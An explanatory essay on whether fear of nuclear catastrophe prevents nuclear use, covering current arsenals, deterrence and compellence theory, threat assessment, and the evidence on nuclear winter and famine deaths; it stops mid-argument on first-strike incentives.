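# Does fear of nuclear catastrophe prevent nuclear use, and what does believing in a world-ending war cost?

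## Nuclear deterrence and the two questions

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Many strategists credit fear for that record. They argue that a government that expects nuclear retaliation will not start a war that could provoke it.

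Many people hold the stronger view that any nuclear war would kill most of humanity or end civilization. This belief makes nuclear war more frightening, which should make governments more careful. But it also weakens deterrence by making nuclear threats harder to believe, because anyone who carried one out would expect to die with everyone else. An opponent who suspects a bluff may go ahead as if the threat were empty.

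### Who has the weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates their arsenals every year. Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s (L'Orient Today, *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026). About 9,745 of the 12,187 are in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest are retired. About 4,012 are deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The country figures below come from SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

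| State | Deployed | Usable (deployed and stored) | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

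These figures are all estimates, and Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 during 2025.

No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those on long-range missiles and bombers. SIPRI's deployed figures exceed this cap partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). Russian President Vladimir Putin had proposed a one-year extension, and US President Donald Trump said that sounded "like a good idea", but no negotiations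 followed. In July, Acton and Panda (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that they knew of no breach of the old limits by either country, but they did not expect the restraint to last. Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations on limits.

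### Punishment, retaliation and allies

A deterrent threat works by changing what the other side expects. Suppose a government would gain G by attacking, would suffer damage C if its victim retaliated, and puts the probability of retaliation at p, which strategists call the credibility of the threat. The government should expect to lose more than it gains by attacking if p × C is larger than G. Very large damage can make up for a small probability. If C is a thousand times G, the expected loss exceeds the gain whenever p is above one in a thousand.

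In 1956, for example, Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising and Western governments stayed out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, that the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. He did not think the West stayed out because it believed the Soviet Union was stronger or expected to come off worse in a war.

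A threat of nuclear retaliation is worthless if an attacker can destroy all of its victim's nuclear forces first. The ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back is called second-strike capability. Countries usually get it from submarines, which are hard to find. France has four nuclear-armed submarines and routinely keeps one at sea, as Perkovich (2026) notes in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*. That submarine could still retaliate if an attack destroyed every French port and airbase.

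When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, each can devastate the other no matter who fires first. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, and the United States and Russia are the standard example. D'Ambruoso (2023) writes in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* that under mutual vulnerability, the "loser" of a nuclear war could still inflict damage on the "winner" that any country would find unacceptable.

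American strategists disagree about whether mutual vulnerability is inescapable. US war plans include the option of striking an enemy's nuclear forces first to reduce the damage it could do in return. Acton and Panda explain that this option pushes arsenals upward because planners generally assume they need two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile silo. Each new Chinese silo is therefore a reason to add American warheads. Critics of the policy answer that Russia and China can always keep enough weapons safe to make it futile, however many warheads the United States adds.

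A state can also make a nuclear threat to protect an ally, which is called extended deterrence. The United States, for example, has committed to defend Estonia, a NATO member on Russia's border, and it extends such protection to more than thirty countries. A promise to defend an ally is harder to believe than a promise to defend oneself. Schelling observed that no one doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The French leader Charles de Gaulle worried that the United States would not "trade New York for Paris", and France built its own nuclear weapons.

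### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined for want of a better one, uses a threat to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. He illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters the next driver from coming through, and leaves that driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has a harder job, and must go so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash.

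A deterrent threat can therefore stand indefinitely, and whoever makes it hopes never to carry it out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, since without one the opponent can always put off complying. Whoever makes it must also specify how much compliance is enough. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. And the opponent must believe that complying will end the pressure, or it has no reason to comply.

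Very destructive weapons are better suited to deterring an action than to forcing one. A tripwire can threaten damage far out of proportion to whatever it protects, because it never goes off if the threat works. Schelling pointed out that someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless people move is in a weaker position, since nobody need believe the threat until the bomb is thrown. Governments have seldom spelled out the nuclear threats behind their demands. *Standoffs* quotes the political scientist Robert Art, who found such threats "guarded, ambiguous", or loose enough to allow backtracking.

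The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 involved both kinds of threat. President John F. Kennedy's demand that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba was compellence. He also declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union", which was deterrence because nobody had launched one. The naval blockade fell between the two. It was part of the pressure to remove the missiles, but once the ships were in place, the Soviet government had about two days to decide whether its steamers would seek a collision.

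### A detonation, a threat and a general war

People often use "nuclear war" and "nuclear threat" without distinguishing between a threat to use a nuclear weapon, the detonation of one, and a war in which two states fire large parts of their arsenals at each other.

Threats are by far the most common of these, but most of what newspapers call threats is something weaker. Perkovich sorts them by what the leader says and does. An allusion reminds the audience that the weapons exist, as when Trump wrote in January 2018 that his nuclear button was bigger than North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's. A gesture is a visible change in the forces, with no intention to fire. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Emmanuel Macron sent two more French submarines to join the one already at sea. He did not announce the move but expected Russia to notice. Preparation means readying weapons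 for possible launch, such as by taking warheads out of storage and mounting them on missiles. An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by gestures or preparation, that nuclear use may be imminent unless the other side refrains from something or changes course. Perkovich counts very few credible threats since 1962.

Limited nuclear use means detonating one or a few weapons with the intention of stopping there. Whether it would stop there is disputed. GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse* (2026), an opinion article, argues that one small weapon fired at a military target would more likely lead to frantic diplomacy than a full exchange, since both governments would want to survive and the rest of the world would press them to stop. Schelling thought of first use as a slippery slope, with neither side sure it could stop the escalation. Both views are conjecture,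 because no state has detonated a nuclear weapon against an opponent that could respond with its own.

Kennedy's declaration shows how a threat can deliberately tie a single detonation to a general war. He threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union for one missile from Cuba, though his administration's policy since 1961 had been to keep any response in proportion to the provocation. Schelling thought that just making the threat made such a war somewhat more likely if a missile did go off.

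The distinction also affects how much official assurances rule out. In Shenzhen the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A government could sincerely mean that about a general war and still plan for limited use. By Acton and Panda's count, the United States deploys around 425 warheads with lower-yield options for limited strikes. Its current strategy rests partly on the premise that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war.

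### The two questions

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the prospect of catastrophe does prevent nuclear use. He held that as war becomes more destructive, the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero". *Perfect Deterrence Theory* treats this claim as typical of one school of deterrence theory. If Waltz was right, fear of the weapons is what prevents their use, and making nuclear war look less terrible would be dangerous.

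The long record of non-use fits this claim but does not establish it. D'Ambruoso credits mutual vulnerability, the fear of uncontrolled escalation, and a tradition of non-use. The last of these need not rest on fear of retaliation. There have been few crises in which a leader might really have used nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell these causes apart. Luck may also have played a part.

The other question is what follows from believing that the catastrophe would be total. The number of people a nuclear war would kill is a factual matter that researchers have tried to estimate. But a government that expects the end of civilization will behave the same way whether or not it is right, and so will its voters and allies. Perkovich thinks that leaders who invoke nuclear weapons appeal to something cruder than a calculation of risk. People dread even coming near a nuclear war, and leaders can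 exploit that dread in ways that multiplying a probability by a consequence does not capture.

### Two ways to misjudge a threat

A government can err by yielding to an empty nuclear threat, which gives a bully what Perkovich calls a "cheap win", or by defying a real one and suffering a nuclear attack over something it might have conceded.

The evidence rarely settles which kind of threat a leader has made. Leaders speak vaguely to frighten more people and to leave themselves a way out, and sometimes they have not decided what they will do. During the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969, a Soviet writer with links to the KGB, the Soviet security service, published an article in a London newspaper stating that Soviet nuclear installations were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. The article ended by saying that Moscow was making no noticeable preparations for war, so a reader in Beijing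 could have taken it as either kind of threat.

With evidence like this, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. McClelland (2011) explains this trade-off for intelligence analysts in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*. Evidence of danger comes in degrees, but an alarm is either on or off, so someone has to choose how much evidence is enough to trigger it. A low threshold catches most real dangers but produces many false alarms, which can be reduced only by missing more real dangers.

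McClelland gives an example from the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark judged an approaching Iraqi jet not to be hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. McClelland thinks it likely that the first disaster had made commanders in the Gulf quicker to fire. Two incidents cannot prove this, but in experiments people do shift their thresholds when the consequences of the two errors change.

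A government determined never to fall for a nuclear bluff will demand strong evidence before it yields, so it will defy more threats that are real. If it is instead determined never to provoke a nuclear attack, it will yield on weak evidence and give in to more bluffs. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. Perkovich suggests asking whether the person with launch authority made the threat, whether it contained a clear demand, and whether any physical preparations were secret. Secrecy matters because a government that intends to fire has reason to hide its preparations, while one that intends only to frighten does not.

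Believing that a nuclear war would end the world lowers the probability at which a government should yield to a nuclear threat. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, S what the government loses by yielding, and L what it loses if it refuses and the threat is real. The expected loss from refusing is p × L, so yielding is the smaller loss whenever p is greater than S divided by L. If a nuclear attack would be a hundred times as bad as the concession, the government should yield to any threat it thinks is more than 1 percent likely to be real. If it expects the attack to end civilization, and counts that as ten thousand times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01 percent, and almost any threat is enough to justify yielding. (S should also include the encouragement that a concession gives to the next threat, which raises the threshold.) But the government making the threat may also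 believe the war would end civilization, which would give it less reason to carry out the threat and so lower p. Whether the threatened government then has more or less reason to yield depends on whether the threshold or p falls by a larger factor.

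## How much destruction a nuclear war would cause

Blast, heat and radiation from a nuclear war would kill people in and around the targets, most of them within weeks. Published estimates of these deaths run from tens of millions for a regional war to hundreds of millions for a US-Russian one. Hunger would kill others over the following years, possibly in countries far from the fighting. Estimates of deaths from a colder climate range from few or none to more than five billion. Anyone who argues that people exaggerate the effects of nuclear war, as the social scientist Brian Martin has, therefore needs to specify which effects.

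### One bomb

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or 15 kilotons. Estimates of the deaths by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000. Many of today's warheads have yields of 100 kilotons or more, but damage does not grow in proportion to yield. The radius r of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root:

r = r₁ × W^(1/3)

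Here r₁ is the radius for a one-kiloton bomb and W is the yield in kilotons. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, gives the radius of heavy blast damage as 0.76 kilometres for a 20-kiloton bomb and 2.8 kilometres for a bomb fifty times as powerful. The larger bomb therefore wrecks about 14 times the area. Several small warheads can destroy more of a city than one large one with the same total yield.

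Fire can spread the destruction much further. About a third of a bomb's energy comes out as heat, which can ignite materials kilometres away. In Hiroshima the fires merged into a firestorm, a single fire that sucks in air from all sides and burns nearly everything inside it. It covered almost 12 square kilometres, about six times the area that a 20-kiloton blast would heavily damage. The fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter of that area. Hills had shielded parts of the city from the heat, and there may have been less to burn.

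The amount of radioactive fallout depends mainly on how high the bomb explodes. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a 1979 study for Congress, explains that the explosion scoops up most of the dangerous particles from the ground. A burst high in the air therefore causes far less fallout than one whose fireball touches the surface.

### From a regional war to a US-Russian war

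The best-known estimates for larger wars come from a 2022 *Nature Food* study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues. They modelled five wars between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its allies, all involving attacks on cities and industrial areas.

| War | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
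|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

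India and Pakistan together have about 360 warheads, so they could not yet fight the 500-warhead war. The US-Russian war would use more warheads than the two countries now have deployed, but fewer than are in their usable stockpiles.

The 360 million direct deaths in the largest war would be less than 5 percent of the people now alive. Cancers from fallout would add comparatively few deaths. Atomic Archive gives an estimate of 1 to 5.5 million eventual cancer deaths inside the United States from an attack with 3,325 weapons. Those weapons had about fifteen times the combined yield of the 4,400 in the table.

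Hunger causes more than 90% of the deaths in the largest war. That part of the estimate depends on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet.

### The warning of 1983

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan introduced the idea of nuclear winter to a wide public in December 1983. In their main case, a Soviet-American war with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, they calculated that fires would release about 225 million tonnes of smoke and that temperatures in the interiors of the northern continents would fall far below freezing, even in summer.

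Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes the debate that followed. Large studies later in the 1980s predicted less extreme freezing than the first one, but still a global catastrophe. Sagan concluded that a country that launched a nuclear attack could ruin itself even if nobody fired back. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but thought the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know whether it would.

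Interest in the climate effects of nuclear war faded after the Cold War but revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers and others calculated that a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities could cool the whole planet. Although global arsenals had shrunk by then, cities had grown, and soot stayed in the air longer in the new climate models than in the old ones.

### What would burn

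The soot from a fire is the product of four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

The area burned depends first on the targets, since cities hold much more fuel than most military sites. The National Academies review proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model. The total yields below are calculated from its figures.

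| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large: United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 815 |
| Moderate: United States and China | 400 | 180 | 154 |
| Regional: India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 3 |
| A single warhead to "demonstrate resolve" | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The committee assumed that each country would fire about half its weapons, because some would be in reserve or under repair and the war might stop before either side used the rest. It also assumed that most warheads would be aimed at military targets, mostly outside cities. It did not estimate how likely any scenario was, and it warned that the real number of warheads could be more than double its figure or less than half.

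These assumptions differ from Xia's. In her smallest war, India and Pakistan explode 100 warheads over urban targets. In the committee's regional war, they explode 150 warheads, but only 20 in or near cities. If the fires in each city were similar in both wars, the committee's war would produce roughly a quarter as much urban soot. The committee's US-China war has less than a fifth of the total yield of its US-Russian war but almost the same yield in or near cities, so it could produce a similar amount of soot.

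For the next quantity, fuel, Toon and his colleagues assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material for each person in a developed country. Other researchers surveyed Washington, DC, and found about 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) has since mapped the burnable mass of buildings, their contents and private cars across the mainland United States, in squares 250 metres wide. Toon and Robock, who relied on the old average, are helping to replace it as co-authors of the paper. The map does not cover the cities of Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

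By the usual criteria, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of more than about 1.3 square kilometres. Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943, had around 150 kilograms of fuel per square metre. A 1991 survey put American cities at only 14 to 21 on average, though their centres hold much more. The 1979 study reproduced by Atomic Archive already mentioned experts who thought American and Soviet cities had too little fuel for firestorms.

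Most nuclear winter studies assume that every bomb starts a mass fire, which the National Academies committee considered unlikely. Collapsed concrete can bury fuel and keep it from burning. But broken gas lines can start new fires, and in Hiroshima the bomb killed many of the firefighters and destroyed most of their equipment.

Finally, estimates differ on how much soot each kilogram of burning fuel gives off. Toon and colleagues used an average of 20 grams in a 2019 study of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. A recent review of measurements recommends about 8 grams for burning buildings, and forests produce about half a gram. Burning oil produces 40 or 50 grams, so a city with refineries or large fuel depots could exceed Toon's average.

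Estimates of soot depend heavily on how much fuel is assumed to burn and how much soot it gives off. For a rough calculation, suppose that a hundred bombs each burn an area where 200,000 people live, with 11 tonnes of fuel per person. If all the fuel burns and each kilogram gives off 20 grams of soot, the fires produce 4.4 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million in Xia's smallest war. If only half the fuel burns and each kilogram gives off 8 grams, they produce about 0.9 million tonnes.

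### How high the smoke would rise

Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere in about a week. The stratosphere, which begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Scientists disagree mainly about how much of the smoke would get that high.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main US weapons laboratory, re-examined the war with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs. Earlier studies had assumed that the soot reached the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team simulated in detail how a fire would spread and its smoke would rise, then fed the result into a climate model. They assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which would overstate the amount, and got 3.7 million tonnes. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. None of their simulations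 produced a nuclear winter.

They also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the upper atmosphere, and got a cooling similar to what Robock and Toon had found. So the two groups largely agreed about what soot would do once it was high enough, but disagreed about how much soot the fires would lift that high.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that Reisner's team had simulated an area with far too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city, and had stopped the simulation too early. Reisner's team stood by its result. A 2020 study by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore suggests that differing assumptions about fuel help explain the disagreement. When they assumed 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre and burned all of it, the smoke rose high enough to cool the planet. With about 10 kilograms, close to Reisner's figure, the smoke had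 no global effect. The amount of fuel in Karachi or Delhi is still uncertain, and each group could be right about a different kind of city.

Observations of real fires give some support to both sides. Moisture condensing in a smoke plume releases heat, which can lift the plume by several kilometres, so a simulation with dry air will underestimate its height. Sunlight also warms dark smoke and makes it rise further. During the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, satellites tracked smoke climbing from 14 to 30 kilometres over about three months. The National Academies committee estimated that about a quarter of the particles from those fires reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate. Forest fires are an imperfect guide to burning cities, but they show that smoke from surface fires can reach the stratosphere.

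Several nuclear war studies treat the smoke in the stratosphere as pure black carbon, which absorbs the most sunlight and rises fastest. The same Australian fires cast doubt on that assumption, because researchers could reproduce the smoke's climb with only about 2.5 percent black carbon and the rest paler organic material. City smoke should contain more black carbon than that, but nobody knows how much. If it is far from pure black carbon, it will not rise as high or stay up as long as those studies assume.

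### Darkness and cold

Estimates of how long the soot would last differ between models, even when they start with the same amount at the same height. With 5 million tonnes, about two-thirds of the soot is gone after two or three years in one model and after about eight years in another. A food reserve that would carry a country through the shorter period might not be enough for the longer one.

Estimates of the loss of sunlight differ less. The National Academies committee estimates that each million tonnes of soot, up to 5 million, reduces the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. Five million tonnes would therefore block about 7 percent of the global average. Each additional tonne blocks less than the one before, because the air is already dark. If a war expected to produce 150 million tonnes of soot produced only half that, it would still cause much more than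 half the predicted loss of sunlight.

Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that 5 million tonnes of soot would cool the Earth's surface by about 1.25°C on average, and 150 million tonnes by 7 to 8°C. They put the cooling at the depth of the last ice age at about 5°C. The land would cool more than the oceans, and rainfall would decline.

Soot also heats the stratosphere and destroys ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light. Simulations from 2025 that included chlorine and bromine from burning cities put the ozone loss from a regional war at about 40 percent, compared with 25 percent in earlier work. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used these and older simulations to estimate deaths from skin cancer. A regional war with 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century. In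 a US-Russian war with 150 million tonnes, the soot would block so much sunlight at first that skin cancer deaths would fall slightly. Both effects are tiny beside the possible famine, though the paper did not calculate how ultraviolet light would affect crops.

### From cold to famine

Xia and colleagues used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how the change in climate from each amount of soot would affect food production. In the smallest war they modeled, global production of food calories fell by about 7 percent over the first five years. In the largest, it fell by about 90 percent within three or four years.

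The estimate of deaths from lost calories assumes that international food trade would stop and that each country would eat what it could produce after using up its stores. It also assumes that food would go to as many people as it could keep alive and that everyone else would starve. Under these assumptions, 5.3 billion people would be without food at the end of the second year after the largest war. Researchers later showed people famine estimates in a survey experiment.

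The end of trade matters most in the smaller wars. A 7 percent loss of food would still leave enough for everyone if countries shared it and fed less grain to animals. The 255 million people without food in that case would starve mainly because food did not reach them. In the largest war, sharing could not make up for a 90 percent loss.

Some of Xia's assumptions make the toll too high and others make it too low. The model assumes that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and that nobody produces food in factories or from seaweed. But it also assumes that farmers keep their normal supplies of fuel, fertiliser and machinery, which a war between the largest industrial powers would disrupt. Each estimate also depends on an assumed amount of soot. If Reisner is right about the fires, the famine in the India-Pakistan cases largely disappears.

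### What the National Academies found and asked for

The National Academies published their review on 25 June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll or degree of cooling for any of its four scenarios. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout, which is a serious gap because more than half of the 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario explode at or near the ground.

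The National Academies committee found that scientists understand the climate much better than they understand the fires that would come before the cooling or the societies that would live through it. Estimates of soot are uncertain because targets and fuel are uncertain, and estimates of famine add uncertainty about trade, government and human behaviour. The committee concluded that nobody can yet precisely predict the environmental or social outcomes of any particular war.

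The committee asked for better evidence at each stage. Military experts should help write realistic scenarios, including the share of each arsenal that countries would use. Researchers should map the fuel in cities, measure the smoke from burning buildings, and simulate plumes with moisture and a realistic mix of particles. They should also study how crops and livestock respond to sudden cold, since most existing work is about gradual warming. Above all, the committee wanted different teams to run the same inputs through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do. *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* (Salem, 2025) reports that, when presenting its report, the committee advised researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases.

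The committee wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to coordinate much of the work on scenarios and fires. Ross notes that university scientists have tended to find severe cooling while weapons laboratory scientists have tended to doubt it, and argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear attack a usable option. This is a reason for outside researchers to check the laboratories' work, but it isn't evidence about how much fuel a city contains. Wagman's study, which came from a weapons laboratory, found global cooling when the fuel was dense enough. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

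### Millions of deaths, billions of deaths and extinction

There is strong evidence that hundreds of millions of people would die if the United States and Russia attacked each other's cities with most of their deployed weapons. Blast, fire and radiation would kill that many even if the climate did not change. A regional war that struck large cities would directly kill tens of millions, and perhaps more than a hundred million. Attacks that mostly avoided cities would kill fewer, and a single small warhead in a remote place might kill almost nobody.

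A nuclear war could kill billions of people, but only if several uncertain things happened together. In Xia's study, deaths exceed one billion only when more than 16 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere, trade has stopped, and people have found few other sources of food. A US-Russian war against cities could plausibly meet those conditions. A war between India and Pakistan might, if the fires were as intense as Toon and Robock expect. The existing studies do not justify a confident probability for either war. Only the largest war in Xia's study kills most of humanity, so the belief that *any* nuclear war would do so goes well beyond the evidence.

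The collapse of civilization is harder to assess, partly because people mean different things by it. Governments, electricity and hospitals could fail across the countries that were hit. Worldwide collapse would also require countries outside the war to fail. Every detonation in the National Academies scenarios is in the Northern Hemisphere, so South America, Australia and most of Africa would keep their cities. They would still face cold, lost imports and possibly refugees. The National Academies committee found these effects on society too poorly understood to predict. A very large war could cause a global collapse, but the evidence doesn't show that this is likely.

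There is little reason to expect a nuclear war to cause human extinction. Xia's study finds that roughly a billion people would survive even its worst case, and that Australia would be an exception to the near-universal food shortage. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States might feed itself if it could grow no crops, catch no fish and import nothing. Its author considers a nuclear winter unlikely to be that severe, and notes that large American food reserves would give the country time to start producing food by other means. Extinction would require the cold to kill the survivors everywhere, including in the places best able to feed themselves, and no published famine estimate comes close to that.

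## How fear of catastrophe restrains an attacker

A large enough loss can deter an attack even when retaliation is unlikely. Most arguments that nuclear fear keeps the peace rely on this reasoning, but they differ over how bad the war has to be and how much leaders have to know.

### The break-even probability

Let B be what the attacker gains if the threat of retaliation is empty, C what it loses if the victim carries out the threat, and q the probability that the attacker gives to retaliation. A conquered province is worth little to a government whose cities are gone, so assume that the attacker enjoys B only if nobody retaliates. Attacking then brings an expected (1 − q) × B − q × C, and holding back brings zero. The attacker should hold back when q × C is larger than (1 − q) × B, which rearranges to

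q > B / (B + C)

With B set at 1, the threshold falls quickly as the loss grows.

| Loss if the victim retaliates (C) | The attacker should hold back if q is above |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

A threat can therefore work even when it is probably a bluff. If C is 99, an attacker that is 98 percent sure its victim is bluffing should still hold back.

Making the catastrophe worse has a shrinking effect. Going from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold by nine percentage points, and going from 99 to 999 lowers it by less than one. An exaggeration changes the decision only if q lies between the old threshold and the new one. An attacker that puts the chance of retaliation at 5 percent would go ahead if C were 9 and hold back if it were 99. Telling it that C is really 999 makes no difference. The last step matters only to an attacker that is already more than 99 percent sure of getting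 away with it. (All this holds q fixed. Retaliation that would destroy everyone may also look less likely, which could cancel the benefit.)

The formula also assumes that a government loses nothing by holding back. A 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article objected that the damage needed to deter an attack can change with how threatened a government feels. If A is what the government expects to lose by doing nothing, the threshold becomes (A + B) / (B + C). With B at 1, C at 99 and A at 9, it rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. A government that is losing a war, or expects to fall, is therefore harder to deter than one that only wants more territory. The article also doubted that leaders who knew the likely damage would always feel it strongly enough to change their minds.

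### What leaders have to know

McGeorge Bundy was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, including during the Cuban missile crisis. He thought analysts who calculated "acceptable" losses in the millions had lost touch with how politicians think. In a 1969 article, he argued that a real leader would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of the country's own cities as a catastrophic blunder.

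Bundy later named the resulting restraint existential deterrence in *The Bishops and the Bomb*, a June 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books. He meant that the weapons deter by existing, whatever governments have declared about their plans. As long as some weapons would survive any first strike, nobody can be sure what would happen once a nuclear war began, so leaders don't have to believe any particular threat to be deterred. They cannot work out q, but they know it is not zero, and for Bundy losing even one city makes C enormous.

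The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons* reports that in 1978 Bundy called the bomb "an unusable weapon of terror" and argued that the United States needed much less than parity with the Soviet Union. If he was right, additional weapons add little. But he also worried that the "sheer sense of danger" had been missing for a decade. This is a difficulty for his theory, because if restraint comes from dread, it can weaken while the arsenals stay the same.

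The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the fullest account of what scholars call the nuclear revolution in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. The revolution was that winning a war no longer made a country safe. As Slantchev (2014) explains in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, an army once had to beat the enemy's forces before it could do as it liked with the enemy's cities, and beating them also protected its own. Nuclear missiles can destroy a country whose army is undefeated, and that country can destroy the attacker in return.

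Jervis concluded that two states with second-strike capabilities should not fight each other, should have few crises, and should find it easier to defend what they have than to take what they want. He also concluded that the number of warheads should have little effect on who prevails in a dispute. His argument requires leaders to know that they cannot protect their cities and that nobody can count on keeping a war limited. Even leaders who think a clash would probably stay small may avoid it because it could escalate.

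In a 1981 paper, Kenneth Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more peaceful, because anyone can see what the weapons would do. In earlier wars, a ruler could misjudge who would win and survive the mistake. Against a nuclear-armed state, an attacker would need to be sure of destroying every weapon, and doubt about even a few is enough to deter it. Waltz therefore expected small arsenals to deter even rulers whom outsiders consider reckless.

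Bundy, Waltz and Jervis each explain restraint without assuming that nuclear war would end the world. In Bundy's account, the fear of losing one city is enough to restrain leaders. In Waltz's it is the fear of losing a few cities, and in Jervis's the fear of losing their country. Rueter and Kalil note in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991) that Jervis's book does not discuss nuclear winter. If the three theorists are right, fear of these smaller losses provides most of the restraint, even without the prospect of global famine or extinction.

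### When fear favours striking first

These arguments assume that a first strike could not disarm the victim. If it could, fear might push a government to attack. Slantchev describes how this could have happened early in the Cold War, when both sides relied on bombers that a surprise attack could destroy on the ground. The Soviet Union would be tempted to destroy the American bombers before they could take off. American leaders would know this and be tempted to strike first, and Soviet leaders would know that too. Strategists call the absence of this pressure to strike first "crisis stability."

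A more frightening war does little to relieve the pressure. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability s that the enemy is about to attack, and that being attacked would cost C, the same as suffering retaliation. Waiting then has an expected cost of s × C, and the threshold becomes

(s × C + B) / (B + C)

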